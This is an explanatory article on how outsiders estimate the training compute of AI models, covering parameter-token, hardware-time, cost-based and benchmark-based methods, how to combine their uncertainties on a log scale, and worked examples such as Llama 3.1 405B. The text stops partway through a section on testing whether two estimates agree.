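# Combining independent estimates of AI training compute and stating their uncertainty

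## What training compute is and why outsiders have to estimate it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to produce an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. The largest language models take more than 10^25 of these operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Researchers use training compute to measure a model's scale, since models with more of it tend to perform better, and some laws use it to determine which models face extra duties. Most leading developers don't disclose the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from indirect evidence: the size of the model and its training data, the chips used and how long they ran, the money spent, or the model's test scores.

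The main source of such estimates is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose public database covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems from 1950 onwards. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), draws its compute charts from that database. Public bodies also work with training compute figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) is a study for the Joint Research Centre, the EU's in-house science service, and the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) include a separate annex on training compute. The thresholds mentioned most often are 10^25 FLOP, which the EU's AI Act uses, and 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model to cross 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold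 a year since 2020. At that rate, it increases from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in under a year and a half.

### What the figure includes

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Chips often do both steps in one instruction, which some authors count as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods part of the database's documentation, counts it as two because chip makers usually do so when they state chip speeds. Mixing the two conventions produces an error of a factor of 2. Some papers use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or roughly 10^20 FLOP.

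A model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers set during training. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the long first stage, a language model processes up to tens of trillions of tokens, and the training software adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. Post-training then makes the model usable. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the software makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

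Training compute is the total over all these stages, but some published estimates do not cover them all. Epoch AI's database counts pretraining, including that of any earlier model the developer built on, and lists fine-tuning in a separate column. A calculation from parameters and pretraining tokens leaves out reinforcement learning. Two careful estimates for the same model can therefore differ just because one covers only pretraining.

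Even the full total covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. It excludes experiments, abandoned models and the generation of artificial training data, which together cost more than the run itself. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at 9.6% of research compute spending for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

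### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, nine of them about compute. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on all nine. AI21 Labs had published a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the previous edition but gave none for this one. Nine of the 13 companies named the firm that supplied their computing power, which is of little use in estimating compute. DeepSeek gave no total but disclosed its hardware and the length of its final run, which make the total much easier to estimate. Wan and colleagues compared their scores with Epoch AI's estimates and found that companies disclosed least about the models that probably used the most compute.

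Disclosure had not improved by 2026. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, December 2026) urges the companies to publish each model's training compute, a number they already have. It quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wants the company to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

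Developers now withhold the inputs to the two most direct methods of estimating training compute. For many of the largest models, outsiders therefore have to rely on second-hand reports about hardware, remarks about cost, and benchmark scores.

### Four routes to an estimate

A parameter-token estimate counts the operations that the model's design implies. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so running the model forward costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this pass costs twice as much as the forward one. In each layer the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the layer's input, and each calculation takes about as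 much work as the forward pass. That makes 4 more FLOP, and 6 in all:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If the developer goes through the same data more than once, the tokens count again each time.

The original Transformer, the 2017 Google model from which today's language models descend, is a convenient test of the formula. It had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 2.13 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^9 ≈ 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI also added up the operations layer by layer and got 6.97 × 10^18. Nearly all of the gap comes from the model's embedding tables, about 62 million parameters that the model uses to look up a list of numbers for each token, which takes no arithmetic. Without them the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18. In very large models, embedding tables are usually a small share of the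 parameters, so the formula is more accurate.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones that process a given token, and only they require arithmetic. If a model has 600 billion parameters and 40 billion are active, using the total would make the compute estimate 15 times too high. Anyone can count a model's parameters if the developer has released the weights, but the number of training tokens usually has to come from the developer.

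A hardware-time estimate starts from the machines instead:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Peak speed is the largest number of operations per second (FLOP/s) that a chip can perform in theory. It depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, and shorter formats run faster. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and some work does not divide evenly among thousands of them. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, because much of it consists of generating text, which keeps the chips less busy. It is hard to say how much lower, and Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in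 the body of their article but 1–10% in its appendix.

In its documentation, Epoch AI estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI reported that the largest version took about 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. OpenAI did not report the number format or the utilisation, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, at which a V100 peaks at 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

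When the evidence allows both methods, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to calculating from hardware and training time, because utilisation often has to be guessed. For GPT-4 it could only use the second method, and its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

A cost-based estimate goes one step further back. Money divided by the price of a chip-hour gives chip-hours, and the rest is the hardware-time formula:

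training compute ≈ (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Epoch AI used this method for Mistral Large, combining the known cost of training with the cloud provider Scaleway's prices to estimate 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The price is uncertain. Denain and Wu, who use the same equation to convert FLOP into dollars, allow a range of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The cost of a single training run is harder to find. Developers sometimes give a rough figure, as Anthropic did when it indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", but more often the available number covers the whole company. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, a total that gives very little information about any one model.

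A benchmark-based estimate needs no information about the training at all, only the model's scores on standard tests. The estimator collects models whose compute is known and, for each test, fits an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to their scores. If x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, a simple version of the curve and its inverse are:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

x = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

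Here m is the value of x at which the score reaches one half, k sets how steeply the curve rises, and ln is the natural logarithm. The inverse turns the score of a model with unknown compute into a value of x. Epoch AI repeats this over many benchmarks and takes the median of the results. It used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus.

Estimating compute from benchmark scores shows how much a comparable model would have needed to reach the same scores, and developers keep finding ways to reach them with less. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while they answer and may not follow the same curve. This excludes many current frontier models. An estimate derived from benchmark scores also cannot be used as evidence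 of how compute affects benchmark scores.

### Why estimators work in logarithms

The formulas based on parameters and tokens, on hardware and on cost all multiply their inputs, so an error in one input changes the result by the same ratio. If the ImageGPT run achieved 45% utilisation rather than the assumed 30%, its true compute was 1.5 times the estimate, or 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The ratio would be the same for a run a thousand times larger. This is why people in the field usually describe an estimate as "within a factor of 3" rather than within a certain number of FLOP.

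An uncertainty of a factor of 3 around 10^25 FLOP gives a range from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. On an ordinary scale this range is lopsided, because the upper end is three times as far from the centre as the lower end. In base-10 logarithms the lower end, centre and upper end are 24.52, 25 and 25.48, which are evenly spaced. One unit on this scale is a factor of ten, or an order of magnitude.

Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, and the sum of many independent errors of similar size tends towards the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the logarithm of a quantity is normally distributed, the quantity itself is log-normal, which means it never falls below zero and has a long tail on the high side. Denain and Wu treat both utilisation and the price of a chip-hour as log-normal. This is a convenient assumption for training compute as a whole, but it may not hold. For instance,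 if the main doubt is whether a developer used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the distribution that reflects this uncertainty may have two peaks.

Suppose an estimator puts a model's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with an uncertainty factor of 3 and a log-normal distribution. The median is 2 × 10^25, so the true value is as likely to be above that figure as below it. Dividing and multiplying the median by 3 gives the 90% interval, 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. The standard deviation in base-10 logs measures the spread. The middle 90% of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the centre, and the logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so the standard deviation is 0.477 ÷ 1.645 = 0.29. Epoch AI's confidence labels stand for uncertainty factors of this kind.

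The geometric mean is the average that suits ratios. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting the result back, and for two numbers it equals the square root of their product. Estimates of 5 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP have a geometric mean of 2 × 10^25, four times the lower figure and a quarter of the higher one. Their ordinary average is 4.25 × 10^25, which is 8.5 times the lower figure but only about half the higher one. Similarly, the ordinary mean of a log-normal distribution is always higher than its geometric mean, which equals its median. The difference is about 25% when the uncertainty factor is 3.

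## Giving each estimate a range

The range around an estimate of training compute has to come from the estimate's inputs. The estimator writes an error budget, which lists every input to the formula with an uncertainty factor, and then combines these factors into one for the result.

Evidence on an input often comes as a low and a high value. If these are the ends of a 90% interval, the central value is their geometric mean, and the uncertainty factor is the square root of the ratio of the high value to the low one. For example, Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range of utilisation for large runs. Treated as a 90% interval, this range has a central value of 39% and an uncertainty factor of 1.3.

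Since the inputs multiply, their logarithms add. When the errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add too. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side for every input and also for the result, so that constant cancels and the same rule works directly on the uncertainty factors:

log F = √((log F₁)² + (log F₂)² + (log F₃)² + …)

### A hardware-time budget

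Suppose a developer trained a model on about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about 90 days, using 16-bit numbers at roughly 40% utilisation. The H100's peak 16-bit speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the central estimate is 10,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimator believes the chip count is accurate to within a factor of 1.3, the duration to within a factor of 1.7 and the utilisation to within a factor of 1.3.

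| Input | Central value | Uncertainty factor | Log of factor | Log squared | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 1.3 | 0.114 | 0.013 | 16% |
| Duration | 90 days | 1.7 | 0.230 | 0.053 | 67% |
| Utilisation | 40% | 1.3 | 0.114 | 0.013 | 16% |
| Result | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 | 0.281 | 0.079 | |

The result is uncertain by a factor of 1.9, which gives a 90% interval of 1.6 × 10^25 to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying the three inputs' factors together would give 2.9, which is too wide for a 90% interval, because an interval that wide would contain the true value more than 99% of the time. Multiplying assumes that all three inputs are at the edge of their ranges in the same direction. Each has a 5% chance of lying above its range, so the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000.

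The last column shows where more research would help most. Knowing the exact duration would reduce the factor from 1.9 to about 1.4, while knowing the exact chip count would reduce it only to 1.8.

Published ranges do not always cover 90%. Epoch AI estimated what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5 from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and a run of 90 to 165 days. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it covers only 80%. Multiplying the logarithm of an 80% interval's factor by 1.28 (1.645 ÷ 1.282) widens the interval to 90%. This raises the factor for cluster size from 1.6 to 1.8 and the factor for duration from 1.35 to 1.5. Epoch AI used these inputs to estimate cost, but combining them with a utilisation of 30–50% and the H100's 16-bit peak gives a compute estimate of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, within a factor of 2.1. Cluster size accounts for most of the uncertainty, even though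 Epoch AI had satellite images of the site.

### Choosing the factors

The arithmetic is easy, and most of the judgement goes into the factors. The spread of a few observed values usually understates how far off an input could be. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) needed the ratio of a server's price to the price of the chips inside it. They calculated three values, from 1.54 to 1.69, and an industry breakdown implied about 1.4. They set the 90% interval at 1.3 to 2.1, wider than the spread of these values, which is sensible with only four data points.

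The usual range for utilisation can be far from the true value, even though utilisation seems to be one of the better-understood inputs. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the Thomson-1.0 language models, applies the hardware-time formula to each training stage separately. Training the larger model would have used 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP if its chips had run at peak speed throughout. The paper's estimate is 4.6 × 10^23, so the average utilisation was about 65%. Assuming a flat 30% would have made the compute estimate 2.2 times too low. The developers measured utilisation while training the smaller model and applied the same figure to the larger one, so it is partly an assumption. Utilisation can also be lower on some chips. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, because its memory and its connections to other chips are slower than those of the H100. As a 10th-to-90th-percentile range,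 that has a central value of 23% and a 90% factor of 1.7.

Even a measured utilisation needs checking before it goes into the formula. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and run language models, divides the observed operations per second by the chips' 16-bit peak. Suppose a run uses 8-bit numbers and reaches 40% of the chips' 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak. Its utilisation by this definition is 80%, and multiplying that by the 8-bit peak gives twice the true compute. For Google's TPU chips, the benchmark also counts only the time the chips spend on the model's arithmetic, so multiplying its utilisation by the length of the whole run overestimates compute by including idle time.

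Duration has a similar problem because training runs crash and restart. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a study of the emissions from training open models, multiplies the theoretical training time by a factor of at least one to allow for restarts, debugging and warm-up. An estimate based on calendar time has to exclude this time instead, by reducing either the duration or the utilisation, but not both.

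A parameter-token budget has fewer lines. If the developer has released the weights and reported the number of training tokens, hardly any uncertainty remains except in the formula. The 6 in it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage, which CCL-Bench 1.0 includes as an extra term:

FLOP per token ≈ 6 × (active parameters − embedding parameters) + 12 × layers × heads × head size × sequence length

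In a model with 400 billion active parameters, 100 layers, and 128 heads of size 128, the extra term adds about 7% when the training passages are 8,192 tokens long. At 131,072 tokens it more than doubles the total. Developers usually train on passages of that length only briefly, so the error over a whole run is far smaller.

For a closed model, the parameter and token counts are guesses. If the active parameters are known within a factor of 1.5 and the tokens within a factor of 2, the compute is uncertain by a factor of 2.2. A count of pretraining tokens also leaves out post-training. Post-training can only increase the total, so the estimator should add a figure for it to the central value. Widening the range on both sides would allow for compute below the pretraining total, which is impossible.

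### When the errors are not independent bell curves

The rule of adding squared logs assumes that each input has one most likely value and that the inputs are independent. Both assumptions can fail in a hardware-time estimate.

The number format is the clearest case. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones (Denain and Wu's figures for the H800 differ by a factor of 1.5). If the developer does not disclose the format, the estimate for the 10,000-chip run above could be either about 3.1 × 10^25 or about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming the same utilisation. The gap can be larger for older hardware. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100 chip, but its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units. Epoch AI reckons that this missing information alone could change the compute estimate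 by a factor of 4.

The distribution has two peaks only if the other inputs are known precisely enough. Two equally likely bell curves merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In the worked case, the centres are a factor of 2 apart, or 0.30 on the log scale, and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the curves merge. If the two formats are equally likely, the 90% interval is 1.9 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, a factor of 2.3 either side of 4.4 × 10^25. The peaks separate once everything else is known within a factor of about 1.8. If everything else is known within a factor of 1.2, the midpoint of 4.4 × 10^25 is three standard deviations from either peak, so the run's true compute is almost certainly not close to that central estimate. In that case, it is better to give both figures, with a probability for each.

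Number format and utilisation also tend to vary together. A chip that performs 4.9 × 10^14 operations a second is running at 50% utilisation if it uses 16-bit numbers, or at 25% if it uses 8-bit numbers, because its peak speed is twice as high in the 8-bit format. An estimator who doubles the peak because the run might have been 8-bit, but keeps utilisation at 50%, gets twice the true speed. The simplest remedy is to replace both inputs with the speed each chip achieved, which developers sometimes report. The team behind BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, reported 150 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, as Cottier and colleagues note in their cost checks.

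When two inputs cannot be merged, the rule needs a further term. With a correlation of ρ between the errors in their logs,

(log F)² = (log F₁)² + (log F₂)² + 2ρ × log F₁ × log F₂

If two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and their errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of 1.8. If the errors always move together (ρ = 1), the factor is 2.25, and if one input is always too high by the same factor that the other is too low (ρ = −1), the errors cancel. Negative correlation is common when the estimator knows the total number of chip-hours but not how it divides into chips and days. Positive correlation is easier to overlook. For example, if the cluster size and the run length both came from one anonymous source who is unreliable, both could be wrong in the same direction.

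Some reports supply only a limit. If a company announces a cluster of 100,000 chips, the run used at most that many and may have used far fewer. Anthropic told One Useful Thing, a newsletter on AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". That rules out values above 10^26 but doesn't help choose among the lower ones. The estimator should cut off the part of the distribution above the limit and scale up the rest so the probabilities again add to one. Starting from a median of 5 × 10^25 with a factor of 4, this lowers the median to 4.0 × 10^25 and gives a 90% interval of 1.1 × 10^25 to 8.9 × 10^25. The interval is now lopsided even on a log scale, extending a factor of 3.5 below the median and 2.2 above it.

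Lower limits work the same way. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said that it used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The same company had reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the earlier and weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the newer model had used at least as much, and entered 1.0 × 10^25. A figure given as a share of another model's compute is also subject to all the uncertainty about that model's compute.

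### From dollars to operations

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also a good example of a cost-based estimate, because almost the only evidence is Anthropic's remark that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI used this to derive a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. The geometric mean of the two ends is 3.3 × 10^25, so the central estimate is consistent with a log-normal distribution with an uncertainty factor of 3.

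Such a range depends on the training cost, the price per chip-hour and the utilisation. The illustrative values below, which are not Epoch AI's own, show how much each contributes. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $60 million, the central value is $35 million and the factor is 1.7. Denain and Wu's price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour is a 10th-to-90th-percentile range, with a centre of $2.12 and a 90% factor of 1.6. Dividing the cost by the price gives about 16 million chip-hours, or 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 39% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit peak. The factors for cost, price and utilisation (1.7, 1.6 and 1.3) combine to 2.1, which gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If Anthropic used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the whole range doubles and its upper end reaches 9.5 × 10^25. Together, the two cases cover almost exactly the range that Epoch AI published.

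The price per chip-hour can cause a larger error than its range suggests, because "cost" can mean several things. Cottier and colleagues calculated training costs for the same models in two ways, one using cloud rental prices and the other spreading the hardware's purchase price over its useful life and adding electricity. The rental method gave costs about twice as high on average. If a developer's stated cost reflects hardware it owns, an estimator who divides it by a rental price will get about half the true number of chip-hours. List prices are unreliable too. When the researchers asked cloud providers for quotes, some were well below the public price, so they used the rate for a three-year commitment by default.

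The stated sum may also cover more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. For the four models they examined in detail, research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29–49% of total development costs. An estimator who mistakes a development budget for the cost of one run will therefore overestimate the compute. As with post-training, this affects where the centre of the range should lie.

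To measure the uncertainty in their cost estimates, Cottier and colleagues ran a simulation with a distribution for each input. It put the purchase-price method's accuracy within a factor of 3 to 4 for models trained on graphics chips such as Nvidia's, and within a factor of 5 for models trained on Google's TPUs, which have no market price because Google does not sell them. They could check the results against only two models for which both the hardware and the cost were public. BLOOM's final training run cost roughly $1.2 million, compared with estimates of $2.0 million from rental prices and $0.8 million from purchase prices. For Meta's OPT-175B, the training log implied a cost of $1.98 million, and the corresponding estimates were $1.5 million and $0.7 million. All four errors are under a factor of 3, which fits the simulated range, though two models are weak evidence. An outsider who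 estimates compute from a model's cost relies on the same uncertain prices.

### Testing the benchmark method

Measuring the error of a benchmark-based estimate requires testing the method on models whose compute is already public, because the estimate has no physical inputs whose uncertainties could be combined. Epoch AI ran a leave-one-out test, in which it removed one model from the data, fitted the curves to the remaining models, estimated the missing model's compute from its scores, and compared the result with the true figure. It also removed the whole Llama 3 family at once, because leaving related models in the data would have made the task easier.

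| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, small | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, medium | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
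| Llama 3 family, large | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

Epoch AI reports a mean error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. An uncertainty factor of about 5 is safer than 2.2, because 2.2 is the size of an average miss and a 90% interval has to include most of the larger ones. The test is also small. Four of the seven rows come from Llama 3, and the largest Llama model appears twice.

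Five of the seven estimates are too high, DeepSeek-V2's by a factor of 4.6. The method overestimates the compute of models that are more efficient than the reference models. If a developer gets the same score from a third of the compute, the estimate is three times too high. Taking the median across many benchmarks removes some of the noise of individual tests, but it does not fix this error, because an efficient model does well on all of them and the estimate from each is too high.

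For the same reason, the method gets worse as the reference models age. Epoch AI cited this when it chose not to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models Epoch was estimating. An estimator who has to use old curves can correct for the drift. If the new model is probably two to four times as efficient as the reference models, the estimator should divide the compute estimate by 2.8, the geometric mean of two and four, and include an extra factor of 1.4 in the error budget. Combining that 1.4 with a factor of 5 gives a total of only 5.2, so shifting the centre matters much more than widening the range.

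Scores are an even less reliable guide to training compute for reasoning models, which Epoch AI left out. These models score higher because they do extra computation while answering, which doesn't add to training compute, and because their post-training is unusually effective. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that reasoning techniques let a developer use roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute for the same performance. That figure is rough and varies by benchmark, but an error close to that size would exceed the factor of 5, so the leave-one-out result does not apply to reasoning models.

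Even for ordinary models, Epoch AI has treated these estimates as a last resort. In a comparison of Chinese and other models based on data from January 2025, it filled in 11 missing values from benchmark scores but kept them out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than the rest. It does not appear to have revised the method in 2026, and its documentation still uses the 2024 models as the example. The closest related change is to its Capabilities Index, which measures how capable models are and does not estimate their compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 update to the index, which now uses a Bayesian model to give better-justified uncertainty ranges.

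### Adding up phases by simulation

The rule of squared logs works for products, but total training compute is a sum of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The logarithm of a sum can't be split into separate logarithms. This hardly matters when one phase dominates. For example, if reinforcement learning is estimated at 10% of pretraining compute but is actually three times that estimate, the true total is only 18% higher than the estimated total. When the phases are similar in size, simulation is the easiest way to get a range.

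This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation and takes a few lines of code. The computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. When the totals are sorted, the middle one is the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. Denain and Wu used 50,000 draws. Simulation also works for the awkward cases above. To represent an unknown number format, the program first picks 8-bit or 16-bit at random, and to enforce an upper limit, it discards any draw that exceeds the limit.

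Pre-training and post-training may have used similar amounts of compute for OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI had assumed that post-training used 1–30% as much compute as the base model. It also cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months, so the share could have been much larger by GPT-5's release in August 2025.

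An illustrative estimate for GPT-5 could assume that reinforcement learning took 10% to 200% as much compute as pretraining, as a 90% interval, and that pretraining took about as much as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o, 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP as 10th and 90th percentiles. Each random draw takes a value for pretraining and a percentage for reinforcement learning, and multiplies the pretraining value by one plus the percentage. The resulting median is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the 90% interval is about 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. Combining the two 5th percentiles and the two 95th percentiles would have given 9 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^26, which is too wide for the same reason as in the hardware-time case. If the GPT-4.5 figure of 2.5 × 10^26 derived earlier is roughly right, GPT-5 comes out lower in about 99% of draws, so the ordering is much more certain than either number.

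The percentage has to refer to operations, because reinforcement learning has lower utilisation and so takes a larger share of the time than of the compute. If it takes 20% of the chip-hours at 10% utilisation, and pretraining takes the other 80% at 40%, reinforcement learning adds only about 6% to the pretraining compute. Utilisation is the least certain input. Denain and Wu's two ranges for it in reinforcement learning, 5–20% and 1–10%, have geometric means of 10% and 3.2%, so the choice between them changes the estimate of reinforcement learning compute by a factor of 3.

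The uncertainty of a sum over several models also depends on whether their errors are shared. Denain and Wu draw a single utilisation and a single chip price in each round and apply them to every model, because they judge that both depend mostly on the market and the period. If ten models of equal size are each uncertain by a factor of 1.7 and their errors are independent, the errors largely cancel and the total is uncertain by a factor of about 1.2. If all ten share the same error, the total is as uncertain as any one of them. A single large, poorly documented model can also keep the total uncertain. Denain and Wu put the cost of training MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million, and that model made up about 40% of the company's training total for 2025.

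## Comparing the estimates and finding why they differ

When two estimates of a model's training compute are far apart, at least one is wrong or they measure different things. Close estimates may both be right, or may depend on the same mistaken figure. The estimator therefore needs to know how large a gap is consistent with the two ranges and where every input came from.

### How closely the methods agree

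Erben and colleagues compared parameter-token and hardware-time estimates for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If the researchers always divided the larger estimate by the smaller, the gap varied widely between models. Log-normal errors with the same average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.37, and nine pairs in ten would be within a factor of 1.9. The reported standard deviation is nearly twice as large, so the estimates probably agreed closely for most models and differed widely for a few. At least one pair must have differed by more than a factor of 2, because ratios between 1 and 2 that average 1.4 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5.

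The same study cites Epoch AI's guide to estimating training compute for the finding that the two methods differ by a factor of 2 at most. The guide makes a weaker claim. Its appendix compares the methods on "a few models" and finds no gap larger than a factor of 1.7, and a footnote adds that the estimates "tend to be" within a factor of 2. A factor of 2 fairly describes the gap between a typical pair of estimates, but it is not an upper limit. The study's comparison and the guide's may also overlap, since both use Epoch AI's data.

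Some of the agreement between the estimates is built in, because developers usually calculate utilisation from an operation count. They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations each token needs according to the model's design, then divide by the chips' peak speed. Nvidia gives this formula in its benchmarking instructions for Llama 3.1 405B. An outsider who multiplies that utilisation by the number of chips, the time and the peak speed gets the developer's operation count back. Comparing the two estimates tests whether the reported chip-hours, speed and token count are consistent, but it can't reveal a wrong parameter count, which would change both estimates equally.

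### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest Llama 3 model, for outsiders to calculate its training compute in several ways. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, reports that the model has 405 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter-token formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total Meta reports.

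Erben and colleagues also made a detailed count, which includes the work of comparing tokens with one another and accounts for the roughly 5% of training done on passages of 131,000 tokens. They got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more. Nvidia's figures provide a second detailed count. Nvidia puts the work of training on one passage at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP, and its example uses passages of 8,192 tokens. At that rate, training on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

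For the hardware-time estimate, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. The paper lists the speed each chip achieved in three configurations: 430 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 8,192 chips, 400 × 10^12 on 16,384 chips, and 380 × 10^12 when the training passages were 131,072 tokens long. At the middle speed, the estimate is 30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The other two speeds give 4.8 × 10^25 and 4.2 × 10^25.

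The hardware-time figure is 17% above the simple formula's estimate and 9% above the detailed count by Erben and colleagues. At 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the detailed count would have taken 28.2 million chip-hours, which leaves 2.6 million chip-hours unexplained. Chip failures interrupted the run about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they reduced utilisation by only about 1%. Fine-tuning on example answers probably added another 1%, by the study's own rough calculation. Maintenance and other idle time may explain the rest, but Meta does not break down the hours.

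### A test of agreement

Whether a gap matters depends on the uncertainty of the two estimates. If A and B are the estimates and F_A and F_B their uncertainty factors, the test divides the gap between the logs by the combined log error:

agreement ratio = |log A − log B| ÷ √((log F_A)² + (log F_B)²)

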